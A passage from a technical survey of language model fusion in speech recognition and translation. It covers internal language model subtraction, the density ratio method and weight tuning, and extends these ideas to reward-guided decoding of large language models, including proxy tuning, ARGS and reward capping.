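The density ratio with separate weights removed 5.0 percentage points of error, compared with 3.0 for shallow fusion. The two methods were nearly equal on substitutions, like the one in the "launch" and "lunch" example, and the advantage came almost entirely from fewer missing and extra words. This is an early sign that subtraction does more than correct the choice between similar words, but only a tentative one, because the weights also affect the balance between types of error.

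The best weights were also well below 1. McDermott and colleagues call the need for weights a clear weakness of the method. They suggest that the language model inside the recogniser may be more limited than the separate one they subtracted in its place.

### Silencing the audio

A more direct approach is to estimate the internal language model from the recogniser itself. Doing this exactly would require averaging the recogniser's predictions over every possible recording, which is intractable. Variani, Rybach and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Autoregressive Transducer (HAT)*, designed a recogniser that allows an estimate without this averaging.

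A transducer has three parts. An encoder processes the audio, a smaller prediction network processes the tokens produced so far, and a joint network adds their outputs and turns the sum into scores. At each step, the transducer either produces a token or a blank, and after a blank it moves on to the next stretch of audio. An ordinary transducer treats the blank as one more entry in its vocabulary. HAT instead gives a probability of producing a blank and, separately, a probability for each token if it does not.

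The second distribution covers only text, so removing the encoder's contribution from it leaves a model that predicts the next token from the previous ones:

$$P_{\mathrm{ILM}}(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(J(g_j)\big).$$

Here $g_j$ is the output of the prediction network, $J$ is the joint network, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. Variani and colleagues justify the shortcut when $J(f+g) \approx J(f) + J(g)$, where $f$ is the encoder's output. The audio and the text then contribute separate factors to each probability, and averaging over recordings affects only the audio factor. They found that the inputs to their joint network mostly stayed in a range where it was nearly additive. The proof also treats the averaged audio factor as the same for every token, although it could differ if recordings on average favour some tokens.

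On Google voice queries, HAT had a word error rate of 6.6%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary transducer of the same size. Both used an external language model, but only HAT subtracted its internal one.

In *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020) applied the shortcut to recognisers not designed for it. For an ordinary transducer, they removed the encoder's output, dropped the blank and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. For an attention encoder-decoder, they replaced the vector that summarises the relevant audio with zeros. At every step of the beam search, they ran the network with and without the audio and subtracted the log-probability without audio, multiplied by its own weight.

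They trained both kinds of recogniser on 30,000 hours of speech from Microsoft services, including voice search, dictation and conversations but no audiobooks. They then tested them on LibriSpeech with a language model trained on the text of books, and on Microsoft dictation and meetings with a language model trained on a broad mix of text. The word error rates, in percent, were:

| Test set | Recogniser | Alone | Shallow fusion | Density ratio | Internal estimate subtracted |
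|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | Transducer | 8.97 | 7.53 | 6.74 | 6.36 |
| LibriSpeech, clean | Attention | 8.61 | 5.33 | 5.09 | 4.87 |
| LibriSpeech, harder | Transducer | 20.23 | 18.88 | 18.07 | 17.01 |
| LibriSpeech, harder | Attention | 22.04 | 13.39 | 12.86 | 12.31 |
| Dictation | Transducer | 16.16 | 15.77 | 15.64 | 14.70 |
| Dictation | Attention | 14.08 | 12.96 | 12.89 | 12.36 |
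| Meetings | Transducer | 20.64 | 20.47 | 20.60 | 19.97 |
| Meetings | Attention | 19.46 | 18.87 | 18.85 | 18.25 |

Subtracting the internal estimate gave the lowest error rate in every row. Compared with shallow fusion, it removed 8% to 16% of the errors on LibriSpeech and 2% to 7% on dictation and meetings. The meeting set has only about 5,000 words, so a difference of half a percentage point there is about 25 words.

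Subtraction improved results on dictation even though the recognisers had trained on similar speech and so had fewer outdated expectations to remove. Double counting may explain part of the improvement, since expectations that are correct in both domains still do harm when they are counted twice. *Librispeech Transducer Model with Internal Language Model Prior Correction* (Zeyer, Merboldt and colleagues, 2021) reports an even larger benefit within a single domain. Its transducer made over 14% fewer errors with subtraction than with shallow fusion.

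### Why subtracting a poor language model helps

These internal language models are bad at predicting text. On speech similar to the training data, Meng and colleagues measured a perplexity of 99.4 for the transducer's internal model and 796.7 for the attention encoder-decoder's. A separate language model trained on the same transcripts had a perplexity of 30.1, and guessing uniformly among the roughly 4,000 tokens would give about 4,000. Subtracting the internal models' scores still worked better than subtracting the separate model's, which is what the density ratio method does.

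One explanation is that a better language model is a worse description of the recogniser. The correction should remove whatever the recogniser has absorbed, however crude, and a model trained separately on the transcripts has learned more than that. Variani and colleagues found that HAT's internal language model improved during the first few passes through the data and then got worse, even on the training transcripts. They offer an explanation based on Bayes' rule, under which

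$$\log P(x \mid y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y) + \text{constant}.$$

Training raises the first term on the right. If the second term falls at the same time, the recogniser is implicitly becoming a better model of the sound given the words, which is the role of the acoustic model in the noisy channel.

HAT also made little use of earlier text. Its tokens were phonemes, and the word error rate stayed at 6.6% when the prediction network received only the last two. The rate rose to 7.4% with one phoneme and 8.5% with none. However, the external language model may have compensated for the missing history, so these results don't show how much the prediction network had learned.

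#### Blanks and missing words

A second explanation for why subtraction helps is that it reduces a bias towards blanks, which has little to do with expectations about particular words. A transducer chooses between tokens and blanks, but the external language model scores only tokens. Since its log-probabilities are never above zero, shallow fusion penalises every token relative to the blank, and a high fusion weight makes the recogniser skip words. Subtracting the internal language model's log-probability offsets part of that penalty.

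Even a very bad prior would do this to some extent. For example, subtracting a uniform distribution over 4,000 tokens adds the same amount to every token's score, which is the constant length bonus that many engineers already use. The bonus also helps attention encoder-decoders, which have no blank.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *On Language Model Integration for RNN Transducer based Speech Recognition*, separated the two effects. To isolate the effect on blanks, they added a constant bonus per token to shallow fusion. To isolate the effect on word choice, they divided the token probabilities by the internal language model's and then rescaled them so that their total relative to the blank did not change. The error rates on the more difficult LibriSpeech development recordings, in percent, were:

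| | WER | Deletions | Insertions | Substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow fusion | 5.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| With a constant bonus | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| With rebalanced word choice | 4.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| With both | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Ordinary subtraction | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

The constant bonus alone produced 0.3 of the 0.7 points that subtraction gained. Ordinary subtraction did better than the two artificial versions together, apparently because it allowed a higher weight on the external language model.

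Comparisons with shallow fusion without a length bonus can therefore overstate the benefit of subtraction. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left such bonuses out of their main comparison. McDermott and colleagues did tune a bonus for shallow fusion, and the density ratio still beat it by two points on Voice Search, so a constant bonus cannot replace subtraction when the domains differ.

#### Whether the prior should be a good language model

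The perplexities also depend on how researchers remove the audio. A decoder rarely or never receives a vector of zeros in training, so its output when given one may be a poor guide to what it has learned. Zeineldeen, Glushko and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Methods to Improve Language Model Integration for Attention-based Encoder-Decoder ASR Models*, compared several alternatives. They argue that if the encoder has a consistent bias, that bias is part of the internal language model, and using zeros wrongly removes it.

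Some of their substitutes were averages of the audio vectors over the training data. Another came from a very small network, which they trained to predict the transcripts through the frozen decoder. On the more difficult LibriSpeech test recordings, the results were:

| What they subtracted | Perplexity of the estimate | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (shallow fusion) | – | 7.59 |
| Separate model of the transcripts (density ratio) | – | 7.22 |
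| Decoder with zeros | 741 | 6.96 |
| Decoder with the average attention vector | 662 | 6.74 |
| Decoder with the average encoder output | 543 | 6.76 |
| Decoder with the small network | 311 | 6.53 |

In these experiments, lower perplexity mostly went with lower error. The exception was an average over the recording being transcribed, which had the lowest perplexity, 274, but a word error rate of 7.01%. That average uses information from the audio, so it isn't a true estimate of what the system expects without the audio. In *Internal Language Model Estimation Through Explicit Context Vector Learning*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2022) also learned their substitute vectors from transcripts, and reported the lowest perplexities among the methods they compared.

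Another option is to improve the internal language model. In *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Meng, Kanda and colleagues (2021) trained the recogniser to predict its transcripts both with and without audio. The perplexity of the transducer's internal language model fell from 99.4 to 52.0, and the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings, with subtraction, fell from 6.36% to 5.30%.

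Most of that improvement seems to come from a better recogniser rather than more accurate subtraction. Shallow fusion, which subtracts nothing, improved by almost as much in relative terms, from 7.53% to 6.47%, and subtraction lowered the error rate by 1.17 percentage points both before and after the extra training. Zhou and colleagues tried the same kind of training and found small gains on TED talks, which differed from the training data, but none on LibriSpeech. Variani and colleagues also made HAT's internal language model better at predicting text and saw no change in the word error rate.

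### The hidden language model in CTC

A CTC recogniser can have an internal language model to subtract, even though it labels each frame independently. Its encoder has access to the whole recording, so it can learn which words tend to occur together.

Yang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC*, tested whether it does. They trained a small language model to imitate the CTC recogniser's predictions without audio:

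1. For each beginning of a transcript, they added up the probabilities that the recogniser gave to all transcripts with that beginning.
2. They did the same after appending each possible next token, and divided by the first total to get a next-token probability.
3. They trained the small model to match these probabilities across many recordings.

In the first version, the recogniser gave the correct token a probability close to 1 on its own training recordings, so the small model learned little beyond the transcripts. One remedy was to mask the audio for some words. Another, called smoothing, paired each transcript with other recordings from the same training batch, so that the audio no longer revealed the correct token.

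They trained the recogniser on LibriSpeech and tested it on TED talks, where it had a word error rate of 18.7% on its own:

| What they subtracted | Perplexity of the prior | WER on TED talks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (shallow fusion) | – | 15.9 |
| Frequency of each token, ignoring context | 1,307 | 14.9 |
| Language model trained on the transcripts | 278 | 14.5 |
| Imitation of the recogniser | 255 | 14.4 |
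| Imitation with masking | 286 | 14.0 |
| Imitation with smoothing | 297 | 13.8 |

Priors that used context did better than simple token frequencies, which suggests that the CTC recogniser had learned some context. But the best prior had a higher perplexity than three of the others. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between a prior's perplexity and the word error rate, and they chose among versions by measuring recognition on development recordings instead. The lack of correlation conflicts with the pattern Zeineldeen and colleagues found in attention encoder-decoders. Both studies found, however, that the best prior to subtract isn't simply the best available language model.

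On the more difficult LibriSpeech test recordings, shallow fusion had a word error rate of 5.3%, and every kind of subtraction reduced it to between 4.8% and 5.0%. Yang and colleagues explain this using the two effects that Zhou and colleagues described. Within the training domain, subtraction mainly makes the recogniser more likely to produce tokens instead of blanks, which even a crude prior can do. In a new domain, subtraction has to change the probabilities of particular words, so the prior's accuracy matters more.

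Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, provide indirect evidence that the CTC encoder contains a language model. When the encoder could use the full recording, adding an external language model cut the recogniser's error rate by 22%, from 5.00% to 3.88%. When they limited the encoder to 0.3-second windows, the external model cut the error rate by 56%, from 40.83% to 18.05%. They suggest that the external model may help more with short windows because these weaken the encoder's internal language modelling. But short windows also remove useful sound, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

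### Where subtraction adds little

Subtraction does not always beat shallow fusion. Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition*, moved an English recogniser from audiobooks to TED talks and a Japanese one from lectures to television. They measured the Japanese results by *character error rate*, which counts characters instead of words. The error rates, in percent, were:

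| | English, test set | Japanese, development set |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow fusion | 12.6 | 24.6 |
| Density ratio | 12.7 | 21.9 |
| Internal estimate subtracted | 12.2 | 23.7 |
| Residual language model | 12.1 | 22.7 |

The density ratio was the worst method in English and the best in Japanese. When the training and test data came from the same domain, subtracting the internal language model's estimate made no difference on LibriSpeech and slightly raised error rates on one Chinese set and three Japanese ones. The Japanese error rates rose from 6.0%, 4.4% and 5.1% to 6.3%, 4.5% and 5.3%. Setting the internal language model's weight to zero would have given the same results as shallow fusion, so these losses partly reflect how Tsunoo and colleagues chose the weight.

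Subtraction can also slow decoding. Meng and colleagues point out that their method needs fewer parameters than the density ratio method because it has no third model. But it runs the recogniser's decoder twice, and in tests by Tsunoo and colleagues it decoded at 0.58 times the speed of shallow fusion, compared with 0.92 times for the density ratio method.

The *residual language model* in the table addresses this with a single network, trained on target-domain text to output the difference between the external and internal scores. During the search, it works like the scorer in shallow fusion and is slightly faster. It reduced the error rates on the three Japanese sets within the training domain to 5.5%, 4.2% and 4.6%.

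Zeineldeen and colleagues (2026) help explain why the benefit varies. They attached external language models of different quality to an attention encoder-decoder and measured how the error rate changed with perplexity. When the external model's perplexity was below about 100, halving it removed about 13% of the errors with shallow fusion and about 18% with subtraction. Above 100, improving the external model made almost no difference with either method.

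The recogniser's internal language model had a perplexity of 110, close to where the curve flattened. Zeineldeen and colleagues conclude that the internal model probably dominates when the external one is worse. If so, subtraction lets a recogniser make better use of a strong external language model but can't make a weak one useful.

### Log-ratios between language models

Several methods for steering language models also add one model's score and subtract another's. In DExperts (2021), Liu, Sap and colleagues steer a language model with two smaller ones, an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text, such as toxic comments. Proxy tuning, which Liu, Han and colleagues introduced in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), uses a small model after and before tuning. Both methods score the next token as

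$$\log P(y_j \mid \dots) + \alpha\,\big[\log \pi^{+}(y_j \mid \dots) - \log \pi^{-}(y_j \mid \dots)\big],$$

where $P$ is the large model, $\pi^{+}$ is the expert or tuned model, $\pi^{-}$ is the anti-expert or untuned model, and $\alpha$ is a weight. This has the same form as the density-ratio score with equal weights.

The subtraction serves a different purpose in each method, though. Speech recognition subtracts the generator's predictions about text so that the external scorer's can replace them. Proxy tuning subtracts the scorer's ordinary predictions, because the large model's are usually better and should stay. DExperts subtracts an anti-expert, which models text to avoid rather than predictions that the other models have counted twice.

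An example shows why proxy tuning needs the subtraction. Suppose the large model and the small untuned model both give a curt reply a probability of 0.8 and a polite one 0.2. Tuning changes the small model's probabilities to 0.5 each, which raises the odds of the polite reply fourfold. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the tuned model's gives 0.40 and 0.10, so the curt reply is still four times as likely and the tuning has had no effect. Dividing by the small untuned model's probabilities gives

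$$0.8 \times \frac{0.5}{0.8} = 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 \times \frac{0.5}{0.2} = 0.5,$$

which transfers the fourfold change to the large model.

The tilted distribution gives this a more general justification. If tuning a model $\pi^{-}$ produces $\pi^{+} \propto \pi^{-} e^{r/\beta}$, then rearranging gives

$$\log \pi^{+}(y \mid x) - \log \pi^{-}(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x).$$

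The difference between the two models' log-probabilities equals the reward used in tuning divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. Adding this difference to the large model's log-probability therefore gives the distribution that the same tuning would ideally have produced in the large model. Emulated fine-tuning, from *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), uses this identity. Adding the difference token by token is only an approximation, as with other token-level methods.

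Liu, Han and colleagues used proxy tuning to steer a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, one tuned and one untuned. This closed 88% of the gap between the large untuned model and its tuned version on tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety.

The identity also points to a possible weakness in GenARM, which adds the log-probability of a preference-trained language model without subtracting anything. If that scorer starts out as an ordinary language model, its log-probabilities at first reflect how common each wording is. Training on pairs of responses corrects this only as much as is needed to fit the pairs, so adding the scorer's log-probability to the generator's may still count common wording twice. Subtracting the log-probability of the scorer's starting model would remove the duplication, but it would require running a third model.

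### Preferences that tuning has already added

Most language models that people use have already gone through preference training. If a developer steers one of them with a reward model, the same preferences may count twice. The tilted distribution shows what happens in the simplest case, where both steps use the same reward. A model tuned with strength $1/\beta$ has the distribution $P e^{r/\beta}$, apart from a constant. Adding the reward again with a weight $w$ during generation gives

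$$P\,e^{r/\beta}\,e^{wr} = P\,e^{(1/\beta + w)\,r}.$$

So the reward counts twice, which has the same effect as tuning the original model more strongly. In the earlier example of a political question, tuning with β = 1 raised the probability of a neutral response from 10% to 23%. Steering the tuned model with the same reward and $w = 1$ raised it to 45%.

Double counting is a mistake in speech recognition, where Bayes' rule determines how much a recogniser should rely on its expectations about text. Here it may not be, because the developer chooses how strong a preference should be. But a developer who picks $w$ without considering the earlier tuning will steer harder than intended.

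A conflict between old and new preferences is closer to the spaceflight recogniser example. Suppose the untuned model is equally likely to give a long answer or a short one. Its developer tunes it on the judgements of people who liked detail, and the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of the long answer. A user who wants brevity then applies a reward that multiplies the odds of the short answer by 3. The odds still favour the long answer, by 4 to 3. Dividing out the old preference would make them 3 to 1 in favour of the short answer.

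Comparing the generator with its untuned version is the counterpart of silencing the audio. The difference in their log-probabilities estimates the preferences that tuning added. If a developer subtracts the whole difference, the result is the untuned model plus the new reward, so the developer could simply steer the untuned model. But subtracting everything would also remove useful results of tuning, such as the ability to follow instructions. Subtracting only part of the difference would be a compromise, much like using weights below 1 in speech recognition.

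The algebra also suggests a direct test for double counting. A researcher could steer the untuned model with a weight of $1/\beta + w$ and the tuned one with $w$, then compare their rewards and their KL divergence from the original untuned model. Similar results would suggest that the reward model repeats what the tuned model had already learned. The rewards used for tuning and steering are often different but related, so only the preferences they share count twice. If both rewards were learned from similar human judgements, any mistakes they share also count twice.

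## Setting the weight on the scorer

According to Bayes' rule, both language models in the density ratio method should have a weight of 1. When McDermott and colleagues used these weights on their Voice Search development recordings, the word error rate was 16.31%. With both weights at 0.5, it was 13.09%. Bayes' rule holds for true probabilities, but the models supply estimates, and the weights have to compensate for several kinds of error in those estimates.

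### What the weight makes up for

One kind of error is poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if the words it gives a probability of 75% are right 75% of the time. Suppose a language model is overconfident, and gives "lunch" 0.9 and "launch" 0.1 when the true probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Its odds are 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, so their logarithm is twice what it should be, and a weight of 0.5 corrects this. The best weight also depends on the recogniser's calibration. If the recogniser were overconfident by the same factor and the language model were accurate, the right weight would be 2.

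False assumptions of independence have a similar effect. The noisy-channel recognisers multiplied the probabilities of every frame of audio, as though each frame were independent evidence. A vowel that lasts a tenth of a second covers about ten frames. If each frame favours "launch" over "lunch" by 1.2 to 1, their product favours it by 6.2 to 1, even if the frames are so alike that ten of them contain little more evidence than one. The language model then needs a weight well above 1 to have its proper influence. In end-to-end recognisers, double counting expectations about text instead pushes the best weight below 1.

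The weight also affects transcript length, because the language model lowers the score for each token but not for blanks. McDermott and colleagues' language model for search queries had a perplexity of 11.1, so an average token lowers a transcript's score by log 11.1, or about 2.4, before weighting. With λ = 0.3, the penalty is about 0.7 per token. They offset this penalty with a tuned bonus for each token. The best bonus was −0.3 (a small penalty) for the recogniser alone and 0.6 for shallow fusion. The language model's average penalty would account for most of that change. With the density ratio, which subtracts one language model's log-probability from another's, the best bonus stayed at −0.3 when both models had the same weight.

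### How narrow the good range is

Because the weight and the bonus both affect length, engineers have to tune them together. These are McDermott and colleagues' word error rates for shallow fusion on the development recordings, in percent, with two different bonuses:

| λ | Bonus of 0.4 per token | Bonus of 0.7 per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 15.84 | 17.84 |
| 0.20 | 15.05 | 16.40 |
| 0.25 | 14.83 | 15.38 |
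| 0.30 | 14.97 | 14.96 |
| 0.35 | 15.07 | 14.87 |
| 0.40 | 15.84 | 15.27 |
| 0.45 | 16.81 | 15.96 |

Shallow fusion comes close to its best result, 14.83%, only when λ is between about 0.25 and 0.35, and the best value within that range depends on the bonus. The density ratio method tolerates more variation. With the same weight on both language models and a bonus of −0.3, its error rates were:

| Weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
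|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER (%) | 18.04 | 14.82 | 13.24 | 13.09 | 13.52 | 14.89 | 16.31 |

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the density ratio has a significantly larger range of good settings than shallow fusion. However, they highlighted results around 15% error for both methods, which favours the more accurate one. If a good setting is one within half a point of the method's own best result, the range is about 0.2 to 0.4 for shallow fusion, with the bonus re-tuned for each weight, and about 0.4 to 0.7 for the density ratio. The more useful difference is that the density ratio with a poorly chosen weight is often still more accurate than shallow fusion with its best weight.

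Setting the two weights separately lowers the error rate a little further but makes a poor choice of weights more harmful. The best results come when the target model's weight is about 0.1 higher than the source model's. Keeping that gap while raising the target and source weights from 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.6 changes the error rate by less than 0.3 points. Changing the gap can raise the error rate much more. With a source weight of 0.4, lowering the target weight from 0.5 to 0.35 raises it from 12.63% to 14.78%.

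A likely reason is that many words are about equally common in both domains. The two language models give these words about the same log-probability, so the combined score includes that log-probability multiplied by the difference between the weights. That difference acts as the fusion weight for these shared words and sets most of the penalty per token.

### One recogniser, four test sets

A weight that works well on one set of recordings may be wrong for another. Meng and colleagues tuned their weights separately for each of their four test sets. For their transducer, the best weights on the external language model were:

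| Test set | Shallow fusion | With the internal estimate subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Dictation | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Meetings | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The best weight for shallow fusion varies by a factor of six across test sets. Part of this variation comes from the scorer, because Meng and colleagues used one language model for LibriSpeech and another for dictation and meetings. But the best weights for the two LibriSpeech sets still differ by a factor of 1.7, even though both sets use the same recognizer and language model.

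The harder recordings got the lower weight, which is also surprising, since unclear audio should make a language model more useful. One possible reason is that the scores in these experiments had no bonus per token. A higher weight would therefore have made the transducer skip more words, and it may skip words more readily when the audio is poor. The much higher weights in the right-hand column fit this explanation, because subtracting the internal estimate cancels part of the language model's penalty on each token.

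Translators show how much the weight depends on what else is in the sum. Subramanian, Hrinchuk and colleagues (2021), in *NVIDIA NeMo's Neural Machine Translation Systems*, used a language model in two ways. For shallow fusion, they found that weights from 0.05 to 0.1 worked well. For rescoring complete translations, they added a third model that estimates the probability of the source sentence $x$ given the translation $y$:

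$$\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\big[\log P(x \mid y) + \log Q(y)\big].$$

Here the best weights were between 0.5 and 0.7. By Bayes' rule, the sum in brackets is another estimate of $\log P(y \mid x)$, apart from a constant. A weight of 1 would average two estimates of the same quantity, so a value not far below 1 makes sense. In shallow fusion, the language model's score instead repeats expectations already built into the translator.

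### Tuning in older translation systems

Statistical translators had a harder tuning problem, because they combined many scores. According to *Bayesian Optimisation for Machine Translation* (2014), the number was usually below 20. Trying ten values for each of 15 weights would mean testing $10^{15}$ combinations. The standard solution was *minimum error rate training*, from Och's *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (2003). It works on lists of candidate translations for a set of development sentences:

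1. The program holds all the weights fixed except one. The total score of each candidate is then a straight line when plotted against that weight.
2. The winning candidate for a sentence can change only where two lines cross, so the program finds the crossings. The "launch" and "lunch" example had one at λ = 0.09.
3. Between crossings the winner stays the same, and so does its error. The program adds up the errors for all the sentences, which gives a function with many small steps.
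4. It picks the interval with the lowest total error, sets the weight to a point inside it, and goes on to the next weight.

*Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016) suggests taking the middle of the interval for robustness. Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit (2008) note in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* that this procedure finds the exact error for every value of the weight, at least on the given candidates.

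Each of these steps is exact, but the whole procedure is not reliable. Changing one weight at a time can lead to a combination that no single change improves, even though a better combination exists. Repeated runs on the same data can therefore end with different weights and translation scores. Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011) analysed this "optimizer instability" in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*. A new method may appear to help only because its tuning run was lucky, so they recommended reporting several runs.

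The problem persisted with neural networks. *Approaching Neural Grammatical Error Correction as a Low-Resource Machine Translation Task* (2018) trained the same system from different random starting points, and its scores on a standard test varied by 3 points, more than most improvements in recent papers on the task.

Fusion usually has only one to three weights, so an engineer can test a full grid and avoid getting stuck in a local optimum. Chance can still determine which of two settings scores better when their results are close. On McDermott and colleagues' development set of about 33,000 words, the best word error rates for shallow fusion were 14.83% with λ = 0.30 and 14.87% with λ = 0.35, a difference of about 13 words.

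### Weights that adapt

A fixed weight is a particular problem when a recogniser has to handle several kinds of speech in one session. In *Internal Language Model Estimation Based Adaptive Language Model Fusion for Domain Adaptation* (2022), Ma, Wu and colleagues trained Mandarin recognisers on short videos and added language models for narrower domains, such as spoken enquiries about books. They tuned the weights for the narrow domain, then tested the systems on general speech as well.

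Their adaptive method compares the external language model with the internal one at every step. With $P_{\mathrm{ILM}}$ for the internal estimate and $\lambda_I$ for its weight, the score is

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda_I \log P_{\mathrm{ILM}}(y) + \max\big(\lambda_I \log P_{\mathrm{ILM}}(y),\; \lambda \log Q(y)\big).$$

When the internal model's weighted score is higher, the last two terms cancel and leave only the recogniser's own score. Otherwise the formula is ordinary subtraction. As a result, the external language model can raise a word's score but never lower it. The character error rates for two of the combinations, in percent, were:

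| | Transducer with neural LM: book enquiries | Transducer with neural LM: general speech | Attention model with n-gram LM: book enquiries | Attention model with n-gram LM: general speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 21.88 | 13.89 | 21.37 | 8.99 |
| Shallow fusion | 14.89 | 28.55 | 16.79 | 39.68 |
| Internal estimate subtracted | 10.47 | 20.36 | 14.82 | 28.28 |
| Adaptive method | 13.35 | 14.81 | 14.76 | 9.21 |

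Shallow fusion with the tuned weights more than doubled the error rate on general speech for the transducer and more than quadrupled it for the attention model. The adaptive method avoided nearly all of this increase. With the n-gram model, which predicts each token from counts of short sequences, like IBM's trigrams, it lost no accuracy on book enquiries. With the neural model, however, its error rate was almost three points higher than that of ordinary subtraction.

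Ma and colleagues suggest that the neural language model predicted general speech too well for the comparison to have much effect. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because if the external model scored higher in every comparison, the method would be the same as ordinary subtraction. Perhaps the penalties that the adaptive method removes were useful on book enquiries, where they would have ruled out words that callers rarely say.

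They also chose the weights that gave the lowest error rate on medical conversations without raising the error rate on general speech by more than 3% in relative terms. The attention model alone had an error rate of 4.70%. Ordinary subtraction reduced this to 3.46% with an external weight of 0.2, and the adaptive method, using the same internal estimate, reduced it to 2.95% with a weight of 0.6. The adaptive method could use the scorer more heavily because it switched the scorer off where it was likely to do harm.

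### The scale of the scores

Zeineldeen and colleagues tested in July 2026 how much a scorer's calibration matters if engineers re-tune its weight. They used a CTC recogniser and a language model on LibriSpeech, and changed the language model's confidence with a *temperature* $T$. If $z_j$ is the network's raw score for token $j$, the adjusted log-probability is

$$\log Q_T(j) = \frac{z_j}{T} - \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}.$$

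A temperature below 1 makes the model more confident, and one above 1 makes it less so. The results on the more difficult recordings were:

| $T$ | Perplexity, development set | WER, development set (%) | WER, test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 135.1 | 3.81 | 4.14 |
| 0.7 | 51.2 | 3.79 | 4.09 |
| 1.0 | 34.1 | 3.75 | 4.02 |
| 1.2 | 35.9 | 3.71 | 4.06 |
| 1.5 | 49.2 | 3.86 | 4.10 |
| 2.0 | 100.2 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

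The perplexity rose to as much as four times its lowest value, but the word error rate on the development set stayed between 3.71% and 3.87%. The formula explains most of this. Dividing the raw scores by $T$ and multiplying the weight by $T$ cancel out, leaving only the last term. That term is the same for every token that could follow a given beginning, so it affects only comparisons between different beginnings.

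Tuning the weight can therefore compensate for a scorer that is uniformly too confident or too cautious, but not for one that ranks words badly. In Zeineldeen and colleagues' other experiments, a better language model did reduce errors. The test also shows that a weight has little meaning apart from its scorer, since 0.3 for one language model may be equivalent to 0.6 for a more cautious version of it.

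This matters even more for reward models, whose scores have no natural unit. Doubling every reward and halving the weight leaves the choices unchanged, so the weight of 1.5 that Khanov and colleagues used for ARGS does not indicate the right weight for a different reward model.

### Too much weight on a reward

When the weight on a reward model is too high, the measured reward may keep rising while the responses get worse. Wang, Lin and colleagues showed this in 2026 by steering Qwen3-8B with ARGS at reward weights of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. They generated responses to 1,000 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. For 300 of these prompts, they used GPT-4 to compare the steered response with the unsteered model's response.

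At a weight of 0.5 there was no sign of trouble. As the weight increased, the average reward rose, but GPT-4 came to choose the unsteered model's response in more than 60% of comparisons. With 300 comparisons the standard error is about 3 points, so this is far more than chance would explain.

They distinguish this overoptimisation from *over-steering*, which Khanov and colleagues had already observed. In over-steering, the weight is so high that the text degenerates and the reward itself falls. A developer who watches only the reward will notice over-steering but not overoptimisation.

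Capping each token's reward at either 5 or 2 lowered the average reward but gave higher win-or-tie rates than uncapped ARGS at the larger weights. With the cap of 2, Wang, Lin and colleagues found no overoptimisation even at high weights.

The tilted distribution shows why limiting the reward works. If all rewards lie between 0 and $B$, steering with weight $w$ can multiply the odds between two options by at most $e^{wB}$. With $B = 2$ and $w = 2$, that factor is about 55, so a token that was a thousand times less likely than the alternative under the generator is still at least 18 times less likely after steering. Without a cap, a reward difference of 10 at the same weight would multiply the odds by almost 500 million.

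A cap also needs tuning, and it is even more specific to the reward model than the weight is. Without a cap, adding 10 to every reward would not change ARGS's choices, but with a cap of 2 it could push every candidate above the cap, and the reward would then have no effect. Capping also removes the distinction between good and excellent responses. In a test on prompts from Reddit, controlled decoding raised the average reward from 2.95 to 3.10, and adding a cap lowered it to 2.96. But ARGS scored slightly higher with a cap (3.29) than without one (3.26).

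#### A different threshold for each prompt

Wang, Lin and colleagues mainly propose reshaping the reward for each prompt. They prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and $B$, the steered model serves the user best when every response whose original reward is above a threshold gets $B$ and every response below it gets 0. The best threshold equals the average original reward that the steered model will achieve with it. They estimate the threshold from a sample of the model's own responses or, for ARGS, from its candidate tokens. In practice they replace the jump from 0 to $B$ with a smooth curve.

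In the earlier political example, setting $B = 3$ changes the rewards from 1 and 2 to 0 and 3, which raises the probability of the neutral response to 69% instead of 23%. With only two responses, this rescaling is the same as tripling the weight. With more responses and many prompts, it in effect varies the weight by prompt, much as Ma and colleagues' method varies it by word.

On the Reddit prompts, reshaping raised the average reward to 3.40 for ARGS and 3.37 for controlled decoding. Across six setups, GPT-4 rated the reshaped versions at least as good as the ordinary ones in an average of 67% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so it overstates how often the reshaped versions won.

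### Calibrating several scorers at once

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino treat the weights as something to learn from a small set of examples with known answers. Their method combines any number of language models and reward models in a logarithmic opinion pool:

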